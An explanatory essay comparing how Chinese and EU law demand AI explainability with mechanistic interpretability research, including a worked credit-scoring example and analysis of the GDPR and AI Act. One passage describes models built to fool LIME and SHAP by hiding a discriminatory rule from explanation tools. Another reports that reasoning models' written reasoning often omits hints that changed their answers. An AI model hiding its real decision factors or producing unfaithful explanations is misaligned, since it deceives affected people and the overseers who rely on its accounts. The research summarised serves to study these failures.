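# Explainability in Chinese and EU AI regulation compared with mechanistic interpretability

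## What explainability, transparency and interpretability mean

Explainability, transparency and interpretability all express a broad demand that people be able to understand artificial intelligence (AI) systems and their outputs. Lawmakers in China and the European Union use the words in rules for companies, and standards bodies define them. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm, also use them in their research. Transparency usually means that information about a system, its provider or its use is available. Explainability, the word regulators favour, means that a system or the people who run it can give an understandable account of an output or decision. Interpretability is how well someone can understand how a model works or what it produces. Some writers treat it as a synonym for explainability, while others distinguish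 the two.

People can sincerely support explainable AI and want different things from it. Suppose a bank refuses a shopkeeper a loan because of an AI model's score. An official at a Chinese regulator wants a general description of how the scoring service works, so that the state can supervise it and knows whom to hold responsible. A European judge wants the reasons for this particular refusal, in words the shopkeeper could use to dispute it. A safety researcher wants to know which calculations inside the model produced the low score. The judge has no use for a diagram of those calculations, and little use for a general description that would fit every customer. The official cannot supervise the service from a letter explaining one customer's refusal. The researcher would reject both the description and the letter, because neither shows that its account matches what the model did. These examples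 are simplified, and real officials, judges and researchers often want more than one of these kinds of explanation.

### Why a model that anyone can read is still a black box

Suppose also that the bank's model is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the network takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

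output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result goes to the next layer of units. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them.

Anyone who has the model file can read every weight and, given enough time, redo the whole computation by hand. If a bank's simple scorecard takes off two points for each percentage point of debt relative to income and adds five for each year in business, those weights explain the score. In a neural network, a weight in the middle multiplies a number that is already a mixture of other mixtures. 张 (Zhang), 岳 (Yue) and colleagues (2026) describe the effect on credit models in *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究*, an article on AI in digital finance in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal. They write that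 after several rounds of transformation, the new variables keep little or no connection with the financial concepts that went in. Looking at single units does not help much either, since one unit may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script alike. People call such a model a black box because they can follow every step of the computation without knowing what any step is for. The same holds for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, whose internal mechanisms Shu, Wu and colleagues call "largely opaque" in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*.

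Secrecy is a different obstacle from complexity, though the two often go by the same name. 张 and colleagues note that some financial institutions keep the details of their models closed to protect trade secrets, which stops outsiders from verifying anything. A legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosure does little to make a complex model easier to understand. If a bank published all its model weights, it would be about as transparent as a bank can be, but the shopkeeper would understand nothing more about her loan.

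### Four things that somebody might explain

The simplest thing to explain is that AI is in use at all, for example that software rather than a clerk scored an application. This is easy to understand and fairly easy to verify, but it does not explain how the software produced the score. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), guidance from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists users' difficulty in telling whether they are dealing with AI as a separate risk from explainability.

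The bank might instead explain the general rules of its service, such as what data it collects, what the score is for and which factors generally count. This description can be accurate for every customer without telling the shopkeeper why her application failed, because two applicants under the same rules may get opposite answers. To tell her that, the bank has to explain the particular decision, for example that her debts were too high for her income or that her shop was too new.

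An explanation of the model's internal computation has to identify the intermediate quantities that the network formed from the application and show how they led to the score. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the attempt to understand a network by reverse-engineering its internal computations. Practitioners describe these computations in terms of "features" and "circuits", roughly the concepts in a network and the steps that connect them.

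These four cannot be ranked by depth, because someone who knows the internal computation does not necessarily know the rest. A complete map of the network might show exactly why the model gave the shopkeeper 540 points, but it would not show that a manager had set the pass mark at 560. The general rules of the service and the reasons for the refusal depend partly on people and procedures outside the model.

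### Four questions for comparing demands

A text's vocabulary is a poor guide to which of these things it is about. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁 [Weng], 2025), a Chinese article on safety limits for AI, applies "transparency" to the algorithm's black box, to human-machine interaction, and to data flows. TC260 uses the same word for disclosing a system's principles and labelling its outputs. A more reliable way to compare two demands is to ask what somebody must explain, to whom, for what purpose, and who can check the result.

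The content of an explanation depends a good deal on who receives it. The law article *揭开“算法的面纱”* ("Lifting the Veil of Algorithms"; 刘 (Liu), 2023) identifies three forms of explanation based on the recipient, which are notice to particular people, disclosure to the public, and filing with the authorities. For finance, 张 and colleagues propose that ordinary customers receive the most important steps in plain language. Researchers and specialist journalists would see the weight of each factor, decision paths and measures of robustness, and regulators would have a full file on the training data, the choice of algorithm and the methods of explanation. Even an honest document written for one of these audiences will usually not give the others what they need.

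How much error people can tolerate in an explanation depends on its purpose. The shopkeeper wants to dispute the refusal or apply again with better prospects, so a rough reason may be enough for her. 翁 wants transparency so that people can establish responsibility after an accident. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treat interpretability as a means of assurance, which gives people grounds for confidence in how a machine learning system behaves. A rough reason is of little use for assurance, because an account that is right about ordinary cases but wrong about rare ones could miss the failure that the engineers were looking for.

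Official texts most easily overlook the question of who can check an explanation. The shopkeeper can check that the bank recorded her debts correctly, but she cannot find out whether her debts drove the score. 张 and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a bank's description of its model with its test reports to catch omissions and misleading statements. This would expose careless or dishonest paperwork, but both documents come from the bank, and they will agree if they rely on the same faulty method of explanation. 张 and colleagues also call for independent auditors because a bank may have a motive to hide its risks. Unlike someone who only reads the documents, an auditor with access to the model can change an input or a value inside the network and see whether the score moves as the explanation predicts.

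### Explanations after the fact, and whether they are faithful

A friend turns down a dinner invitation and, when asked why, says she has to get up early. She gives this reason after deciding, and it may be why she declined, or she may simply dislike the restaurant. Inviting her to the same place on an evening before a free day would provide some evidence. If she declines again, the early start seems a poor explanation of her decision, even though it sounded sensible.

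A post-hoc explanation is one produced after the output, by a method separate from the computation it describes. Most explanations of AI decisions in commercial use are post-hoc. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and a reader cannot tell which it is from the explanation alone.

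Banks can use either of two common tools to produce such accounts. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of the shopkeeper's application, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The facts with the largest weights become the reasons. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's expected score when only the facts in set S are known. The contribution of fact i is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all the orders in which the facts could be added, where S is the set of facts added before i. In their general form, both tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, not the network's internals.

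张 and colleagues report a study of credit-risk models in which SHAP and LIME gave different main reasons for the same refused loan. SHAP ranked the debt-to-income ratio first, while LIME gave more weight to the age of the business. When the analysts grouped applications by their explanations, the consistency score between the SHAP and LIME groupings was usually 0.5 to 0.65, which the article rates as low to moderate.

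LIME and SHAP can give different answers without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME measures how small changes to this application would affect the result, while SHAP measures how the applicant's facts move her score away from the average. But the shopkeeper asked only one question, and a bank that can choose its tool can choose which reason to give her. Even if the tools had agreed, both could have misdescribed how the model reached its result, because they use only its inputs and outputs.

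Explanations also go out of date. Financial firms retrain their models often, and 张 and colleagues point out that a new version may weigh the factors quite differently, so an explanation of the old model no longer fits. Faithfulness alone is not enough either. The complete list of multiplications that produced the shopkeeper's score is perfectly faithful, but no court would accept it as a reason. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the application would have changed the result, comes closer to what she needs. Anyone who can run the model again can test it, but it doesn't explain the model's internal computation.

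### One Chinese term, two English words

The Chinese term *kejieshixing* (可解释性) covers both explainability and interpretability, so a translator has to pick one. It combines *ke*, "can", with *jieshi*, which means both "explain" and "interpret", and *xing*, a suffix that works like the English "-ity".

The Chinese root 可解释 can be translated as either "explainable" or "interpretable". In the keywords of the 2026 article by 张 and colleagues, 可解释性风险 becomes "interpretability risk" and 可解释AI becomes "explainable artificial intelligence". The article's English title also has "interpretability risks", while TC260's own English text of its 2024 framework has the heading "Risks of explainability". The Chinese heading very probably contains 可解释性 too, along with a word for "poor" that the official English leaves out, because the consultancy page Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*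 summarises the same document with the phrase "poor interpretability". The different English words are therefore no evidence that Chinese thinking moved from explaining decisions to studying the insides of models.

The English term a Chinese paper uses can even conflict with its subject. 张 and colleagues write largely about reasons for credit decisions, which English-speaking regulators would call explainability, but their English abstract uses "interpretability". *大语言模型可解释性研究综述*, a Chinese survey of 可解释性 research on large language models, presents this research as a way to reveal the models' internal mechanisms, but its English title uses "Explainability". The survey divides 可解释性 into the transparency of the model's decision process, the user's control over the interaction and the credibility of the output, and lists the lack of a precise definition among the field's limitations. Chinese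 writers can use other words to make finer distinctions. 桂 (Gui, 2024), in *人工智能内生安全治理及发展趋势研究*, an article on AI safety governance, lists 可解释性 ("interpretability") and 可理解性 ("understandability") as separate goals.

The same problem arises in the framework's title, where the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". TC260 used "safety" in its English title. A law firm's note, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), and the state news agency's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (Xinhua, 2024) both use "security".

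Mechanistic interpretability has no settled name in Chinese. The most common one appears to be *jizhi kejieshixing* (机制可解释性), literally "mechanism interpretability", though the evidence for this is thin. The personal reference site Seven Mental gives this term in *Mechanistic Interpretability*. A Chinese version of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses it in the title but has 机械可解释性, closer to "mechanical interpretability", in the abstract. That version reads like machine translation. *Gemma Scope* (2025), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, shortens the second term to 机械解释性.

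These names all refer to the same research, but the phrase 机理研究 covers much more. *大模型机理研究的方法论谱系*, a Chinese article from 2026, translates it as "mechanistic research" and uses it to include mathematical proofs, controlled experiments and black-box tests of behaviour, as well as the search for circuits inside a network.

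## The European right to an explanation of an automated decision

People in the European Union can demand an explanation when an automated system turns them down for credit or a contract. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained such a right, until the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute about a mobile phone contract. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation in Article 86, though it is doubtful that people can make much use of it yet.

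### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22 prohibits a firm from subjecting someone to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must still let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

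The right to an explanation appears instead in recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They give the legislators' reasons and help courts interpret the articles, but create no duties by themselves. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision, and its safeguards include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

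Articles 13 to 15 require a firm that makes decisions of the Article 22 kind to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 13 applies when the firm collects data from the person directly, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies often do. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information, including after a decision has gone against them.

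### The dispute over whether the right existed

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the GDPR guaranteed only a general account of how a system works, not the reasons for a particular decision. The European Parliament had wanted an explanation among the safeguards in the articles, but the final text left it in a recital. A firm must give the notices required by Articles 13 and 14 before making a decision, so they cannot contain the reasons for it. Article 15 repeats the wording of those articles, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and Wachter and her colleagues concluded that it guaranteed nothing more.

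Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information must be meaningful to its recipient, who usually has no technical training, and must tell her enough to use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that an explanation of how the system works in general can be so clearly separated from the reasons for a particular decision. A model of this kind always gives the same output for the same input, so someone who understands the system and knows the input can work out why it produced a given result.

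That last argument is sound for a short scorecard but weaker for a black box such as a neural network. The argument about purpose does not have this weakness, since the shopkeeper from the earlier example needs to know why the bank refused her whatever model it uses. If Wachter and her co-authors were right, the bank could answer her with the same leaflet it gives every customer.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

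A phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells credit scores, but the refusal was the operator's. The Court of Justice had already ruled on this division of labour in *SCHUFA Holding*, a German case from December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score draws strongly on it.

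CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in October 2019, when the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from the firm's statements how it had arrived at her score. The firm had told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling. She then sued the city, and an administrative court in Vienna had to decide what information Dun & Bradstreet was required to give her.

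The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The court had good reason to care about checking, because the explanation CK had received apparently described a different calculation. According to the information the firm had given her, her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

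The Vienna court sent the Court of Justice six multi-part questions. The Vienna court asked how much detail makes information "meaningful", whether the person must be able to verify that the decision rested on what the firm told her, and what should happen when an answer would reveal a trade secret or other people's data.

### What the Court required

The Court first compared language versions of the text. "Meaningful" in English can mean both intelligible and valuable, the Dutch version has a word for "useful", and the Spanish one stresses importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They did the same with "logic", which the Czech and Polish versions render with words for "procedure" and "principles". Then, much like Selbst and Powles, they considered the provision's purpose. They reasoned that a person cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons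 for it, so Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. The judges cited recital 71 in support. Wachter and her co-authors were right that a recital creates no right by itself, but the Court used this one to interpret Article 15, which does create one.

The Court held that a person can require the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The firm must explain this using relevant information and "in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

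A firm cannot meet this duty by "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the operations does not excuse the firm from explaining them. The Court relied here on guidelines revised by Europe's data protection authorities in 2018, under which firms should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria for a decision and need not disclose the full algorithm. Much of the expert's list would therefore not meet the duty on its own. The judgment does not prohibit a firm from supplying a formula alongside an explanation that its customer can follow.

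The Court suggested that a firm could explain a decision by telling the person "the extent to which a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judges did not use the term. They left it to the Vienna court to decide whether one would be enough for CK. The English version of the judgment requires that the person can understand which of her data the firm used. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the firm used them, which fits the judges' demand for an explanation of the procedure.

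The phrase "actually applied" comes close to making faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible explanation of some other calculation does not satisfy it, and the Court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had obtained the "actual" profile if that differed from the one it had shown CK. But the Court gave CK no way to check whether the new explanation is true. It answered the question about verification together with the questions about content, and its answer does not require the firm to supply evidence such as the expert's list of comparable scores. Another part of Article 15 lets a person check her own data, but not what the firm did with them.

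### Trade secrets and the authority's view inside

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket rule, because a supervisory authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. A firm that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it the person receives. Protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

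Under this arrangement, a body outside the firm sees the details. The Vienna court had asked whether that body should also verify independently that the firm's account was accurate, but the Court of Justice ruled only on how much to disclose. Authorities can go further, since Article 58 entitles them to all the information they need for their work, but the judgment does not require them to test a model against the explanation its owner gives.

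Within two weeks, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services about the judgment and people's right to information on credit scoring. It wanted to make firms aware of their duties.

### One refusal, two correct explanations

The Court's suggestion is easy to try out on the shopkeeper's loan. Suppose her bank scores applicants on two facts, debt as a percentage of income (D) and years in business (Y):

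score = 660 − 2D + 5Y, less a further 30 points if D is above 40 and Y is below 3

The pass mark is 560. Her debts are 50 per cent of her income and her shop has been open for two years, so she scores 660 − 100 + 10 − 30 = 540 and the bank refuses.

To find a counterfactual explanation, the bank changes one fact at a time until she passes. With three years in business she would score 660 − 100 + 15 = 575. With two years in business and debts of 40 per cent she would score 660 − 80 + 10 = 590, while at 41 per cent she would get 558 and still fail. Both changes work, so the bank needs a way to measure which is smaller. A common method compares each change with how much applicants usually differ. If the usual spread is four years in business and ten percentage points of debt, the extra year is a quarter of the usual spread and the cut in debt is all of it. The bank therefore tells her that she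 would have got the loan if her shop had been open a year longer.

The bank could instead send her a Shapley attribution, the kind of explanation that SHAP produces. For a model with n facts, the contribution of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of facts in the set. With two facts, the fraction is always ½. The term v(S) is the score when the facts in S are hers and the rest come from a reference applicant. The reference here is a typical applicant with debts of 30 per cent and six years in business.

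| Debt | Years in business | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (typical) | 6 (typical) | 630 |
| 50% (hers) | 6 (typical) | 590 |
| 30% (typical) | 2 (hers) | 610 |
| 50% (hers) | 2 (hers) | 540 |

Debt: ½(590 − 630) + ½(540 − 610) = −55

Years in business: ½(610 − 630) + ½(540 − 590) = −35

Together they account for the 90 points between 630 and 540. On this explanation, her debts were the main reason for the refusal, whereas the counterfactual pointed to the age of her shop. Both calculations are correct. The attribution breaks down the gap between her score and a typical applicant's, while the counterfactual identifies the easiest change that would have taken her over the pass mark.

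The bank also has some freedom within each method. If it compares her with an established but indebted customer, with debts of 45 per cent and ten years in business, the reference score is 620. Debt then accounts for only 10 of the missing points and the age of the shop for 70. A bank that did not want to discuss how it treats new businesses could choose the first reference instead, and its letter would still be accurate.

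Neither letter mentions the rule she would probably most like to contest, a 30-point penalty for businesses that are both new and indebted. Another year in business normally adds five points, but it would have added 35 to her score by also removing this penalty. An explanation of the principles "actually applied" should arguably include the rule. A list of contributions doesn't show this rule because it splits the penalty between the business's age and its debt.

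### How often such explanations mislead

With a two-fact model, it is easy to see what each explanation leaves out. Real models are larger, and users often find that explanation tools disagree, as SHAP and LIME did on the credit applications described earlier. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 84 per cent of whom had met such disagreements in their daily work. The researchers also compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. When shown conflicting explanations, many practitioners picked a favourite method or followed a rule of thumb.

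A dishonest firm can also design a model to fool explanation tools. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model on altered applications, many of which look unlike any real applicant's. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that exploits this. It predicts whether an input is real or generated by the explanation tool, then applies a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to the generated inputs. The discriminatory rule depended only on gender in a test on the records of 1,000 German credit applicants, and only on race in a test on those of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The tools often named an innocuous feature as the main reason instead. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

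Counterfactuals can also be manipulated, which matters more now that the Court has recommended them. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals seemed to require equally large changes from different groups. However, slightly altering the input led the search to a much easier route to approval, which the researchers could reserve for favoured applicants. For some groups, this route required changes up to 20 times smaller than those the ordinary search found. The study shows that firms could do this, but it did not measure how many do.

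Language models raise a related problem because they can write their own explanations, which may be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. If a bank asked such a model to assess an application and justify the result, it could get a fluent letter that omits a factor that changed the decision.

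The rate depends heavily on the test, though. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planting hints. It used pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for pairs on which a model systematically gave the same answer to both questions and justified each answer. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13 per cent of the pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, on 0.04 per cent. This test catches only some unfaithful explanations, so the low figure does not contradict the high rate found with hints. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the percentages may not hold for them.

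A supervisory authority with access to the model could catch some of these faults. It could submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in gender, which would expose the disguised classifier. It could also recalculate the bank's attributions with another reference applicant.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions, so it does not cover a loan officer who reads the shopkeeper's score, weighs it against other evidence and then refuses her. *SCHUFA Holding* closes part of this gap, because an officer who nearly always follows the score is drawing strongly on it. Article 86 covers the remaining cases, at least formally.

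*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, gives the right to anyone affected by a decision that a deployer makes based on a high-risk AI system's output. The deployer is whoever uses the system, here the bank, rather than the company that built it. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also fall under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes judging individuals' creditworthiness. Under this article, CK would have put her question to the phone operator, whereas under the GDPR the scoring firm had to answer.

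The shopkeeper can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article does not define the main elements. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* interprets the phrase as requiring enough information for people to exercise their rights. In her case, the main elements would plausibly be her debts, the age of her shop, the pass mark, and anything else that influenced the loan officer. The system's role would include whether the officer was free to override the score.

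The European consumer organisation BEUC asks for considerably more. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the judgment on CK's case also applies to Article 86, since both concern a right to an explanation and both use the word "meaningful". The argument is persuasive on how intelligible an explanation must be, although the Court has not yet ruled on it. BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. However, a bank's validation records are hard to count among the "main elements" of a single refusal. BEUC asks for official guidelines on the article and, if those prove insufficient, for clearer legislation.

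The right does not cover the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which Steptoe describes as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. EU or national law can create further exceptions. Article 86 also does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, so BEUC concludes that it will not apply where a person can get the explanation under the GDPR. Before the Act was adopted, a commentator writing for AlgoSoc asked what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, and argued that it could still be useful. It seems most clearly useful for decisions in which a human plays a real part.

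### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended timetable, reproduced in *Article 113* by the compliance company Holistic AI, delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and so outside the delayed sections. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, confirms that whatever the legislators did not postpone applies from 2 August 2026. Under this timetable, people have had the right since that date.

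The right depends on the high-risk category, whose rules are not yet in force. Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk and exempts some of them, is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives this argument some support. It describes the provisions that define the high-risk framework as postponed, but does not discuss Article 86. The shopkeeper could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

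Her answer does not deal with the rule for older systems. Under the amended Article 111, in the *Official Journal of the European Union*'s *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start only if the design changes significantly after that date. For credit scoring that date is in December 2027, so no system in use today can yet have met this condition. Read literally, Article 86 therefore binds almost nobody for now. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the exemption broadly in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, saying that once one unit of a model is lawfully on the market, the supplier can go on selling identical ones without additional obligations. Systems for public authorities are a partial exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not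 change.

A court might decide that Article 111 covers only product requirements, not individual rights, but the article's wording refers to the whole regulation. Until one does, the shopkeeper's safer course is to rely on the GDPR and argue that the loan officer merely followed the score. If the officer made his own decision, the shopkeeper may have no enforceable right under either law to an explanation of what the AI contributed. That could remain true well after December 2027 if the bank does not change its system.

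## Transparency duties on AI providers in the EU AI Act

The shopkeeper gets an explanation only if she asks for one. Most of the AI Act's other transparency rules apply whether or not anyone asks, but few require companies to tell her anything directly. These rules are in Articles 13, 14, 50, 53 and 55, under which companies give different information to different people.

Recital 27 shows how much the word "transparency" covers in the Act. It repeats seven non-binding principles that an expert group drew up for the European Commission, the EU's executive, in 2019. Its description of transparency includes traceability and explainability, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of what the system can and cannot do, and informing affected people of their rights. Explainability is one part of transparency here, and the recital does not define it. The articles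 turn parts of this description into duties:

| Article | Who must act | Who benefits | What they get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | Output they can interpret, and instructions for use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | The people who oversee the system | Means to interpret, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
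| 50 | Providers and deployers of chatbots, content generators and some other systems | People who use the system or see its output | Notices and labels | 2 August 2026 |
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | The AI Office, companies that build on the model, the public | Technical documentation, facts about capabilities and limits, a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Mainly the AI Office | Evaluation results and incident reports | 2 August 2025 |

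A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

The Digital Omnibus set the late dates for Articles 13 and 14. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it gives systems built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, later than the 2 December 2027 date for uses such as credit scoring. The campaign group Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* connects the later date with Annex I, which lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. The delay covers the classification of systems as high-risk, their technical requirements, and the duties of their providers and deployers. Until 2 December 2027, a bank that buys a credit scoring system cannot rely on Article 13 to get proper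 instructions and has to ask for them in its contract.

### What deployers and overseers must be able to interpret

The first paragraph of Article 13, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems whose operation is transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The second and third paragraphs require instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, oversight measures, maintenance and logs, and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. If the shopkeeper's bank had bought its scoring system from a supplier, the supplier might warn the bank in the instructions that scores are less reliable for new businesses. Article 13 would not entitle the shopkeeper to see that warning.

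Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system while it runs. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the article's key requirements include that these people can understand the system's capacities and limitations and interpret its outputs correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that they must be able to override the system or halt it with a stop button, which requires no understanding of how it works.

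The article mentions interpretation tools only in passing. Overseers should interpret the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". If the provider has built SHAP into its product, the loan officer should be able to use it. The words "for example" and "available" make it hard to read the clause as a duty to supply such a tool. The article also sets no test of faithfulness for the tools, although an officer who relied on a misleading one would arguably not be interpreting the output "correctly". A plausible but wrong list of reasons could increase the officer's trust in a bad score.

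### Does Article 13 require explainable models?

The dispute about Article 13 is about what it means to "interpret" an output. Suppose the loan officer sees the shopkeeper's score of 540. In one sense, he can interpret it if he knows that about one in eight applicants with this score fails to repay, and that the figure is less certain for new shops. A good leaflet is enough for that. In another sense, he can interpret the score only if he knows why she got 540 rather than 600, which requires an explanation tool or a model simple enough to read.

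The case for requiring explainable systems rests on the first paragraph of Article 13. That paragraph regulates how providers design and develop a system, and it would add little to the next two paragraphs if instructions alone could satisfy it. Recital 72 supports this reading, since it calls for providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guidance, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, links the first paragraph to explainability techniques, which it describes as directly providing the information relevant to explaining an output. But the guidance begins by summarising Article 13 as a duty to supply instructions so that a system's operation is transparent enough. It recommends explainability techniques as a way to comply, which is weaker than saying the law requires them.

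The list of what the instructions must contain supports the narrower reading. Providers must describe a system's ability to supply information "relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable", which suggests that a high-risk system may lawfully lack that ability. The argument is good but not decisive. The same words qualify the information that deployers need to interpret the output, yet the first paragraph requires interpretable output from every high-risk system. The drafters may have used "where applicable" loosely.

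The first paragraph also requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, judged against the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside that section, so the bank's duty to explain a refusal does not formally determine how transparent its supplier must make the system. The bank may still be unable to explain much without the supplier's help.

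The wording seems to require more than clear instructions but less than an explainable model. If a provider retrained its system every week and a credit score of 540 meant something different each time, clear instructions would not be enough, and the provider would have to change the design. But deployers need to be able to interpret only the output, so a provider could comply with a neural network and a post-hoc tool, without knowing which internal computations led to the score. Courts cannot test this reading on credit scoring before December 2027, and technical standards may settle the practical question first.

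### Labels for chatbots and deepfakes

Article 50 requires much simpler information. According to the European Commission's answers on the article, providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot or another AI system, and must mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. The article applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company has built on a model. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that it does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models.

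Companies that ignore these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on labelling by the time the rules took effect, according to Help Net Security. Outsiders can check compliance fairly easily by seeing whether a chatbot identifies itself and scanning files for the mark. Companies can meet these duties without understanding how their models produce answers.

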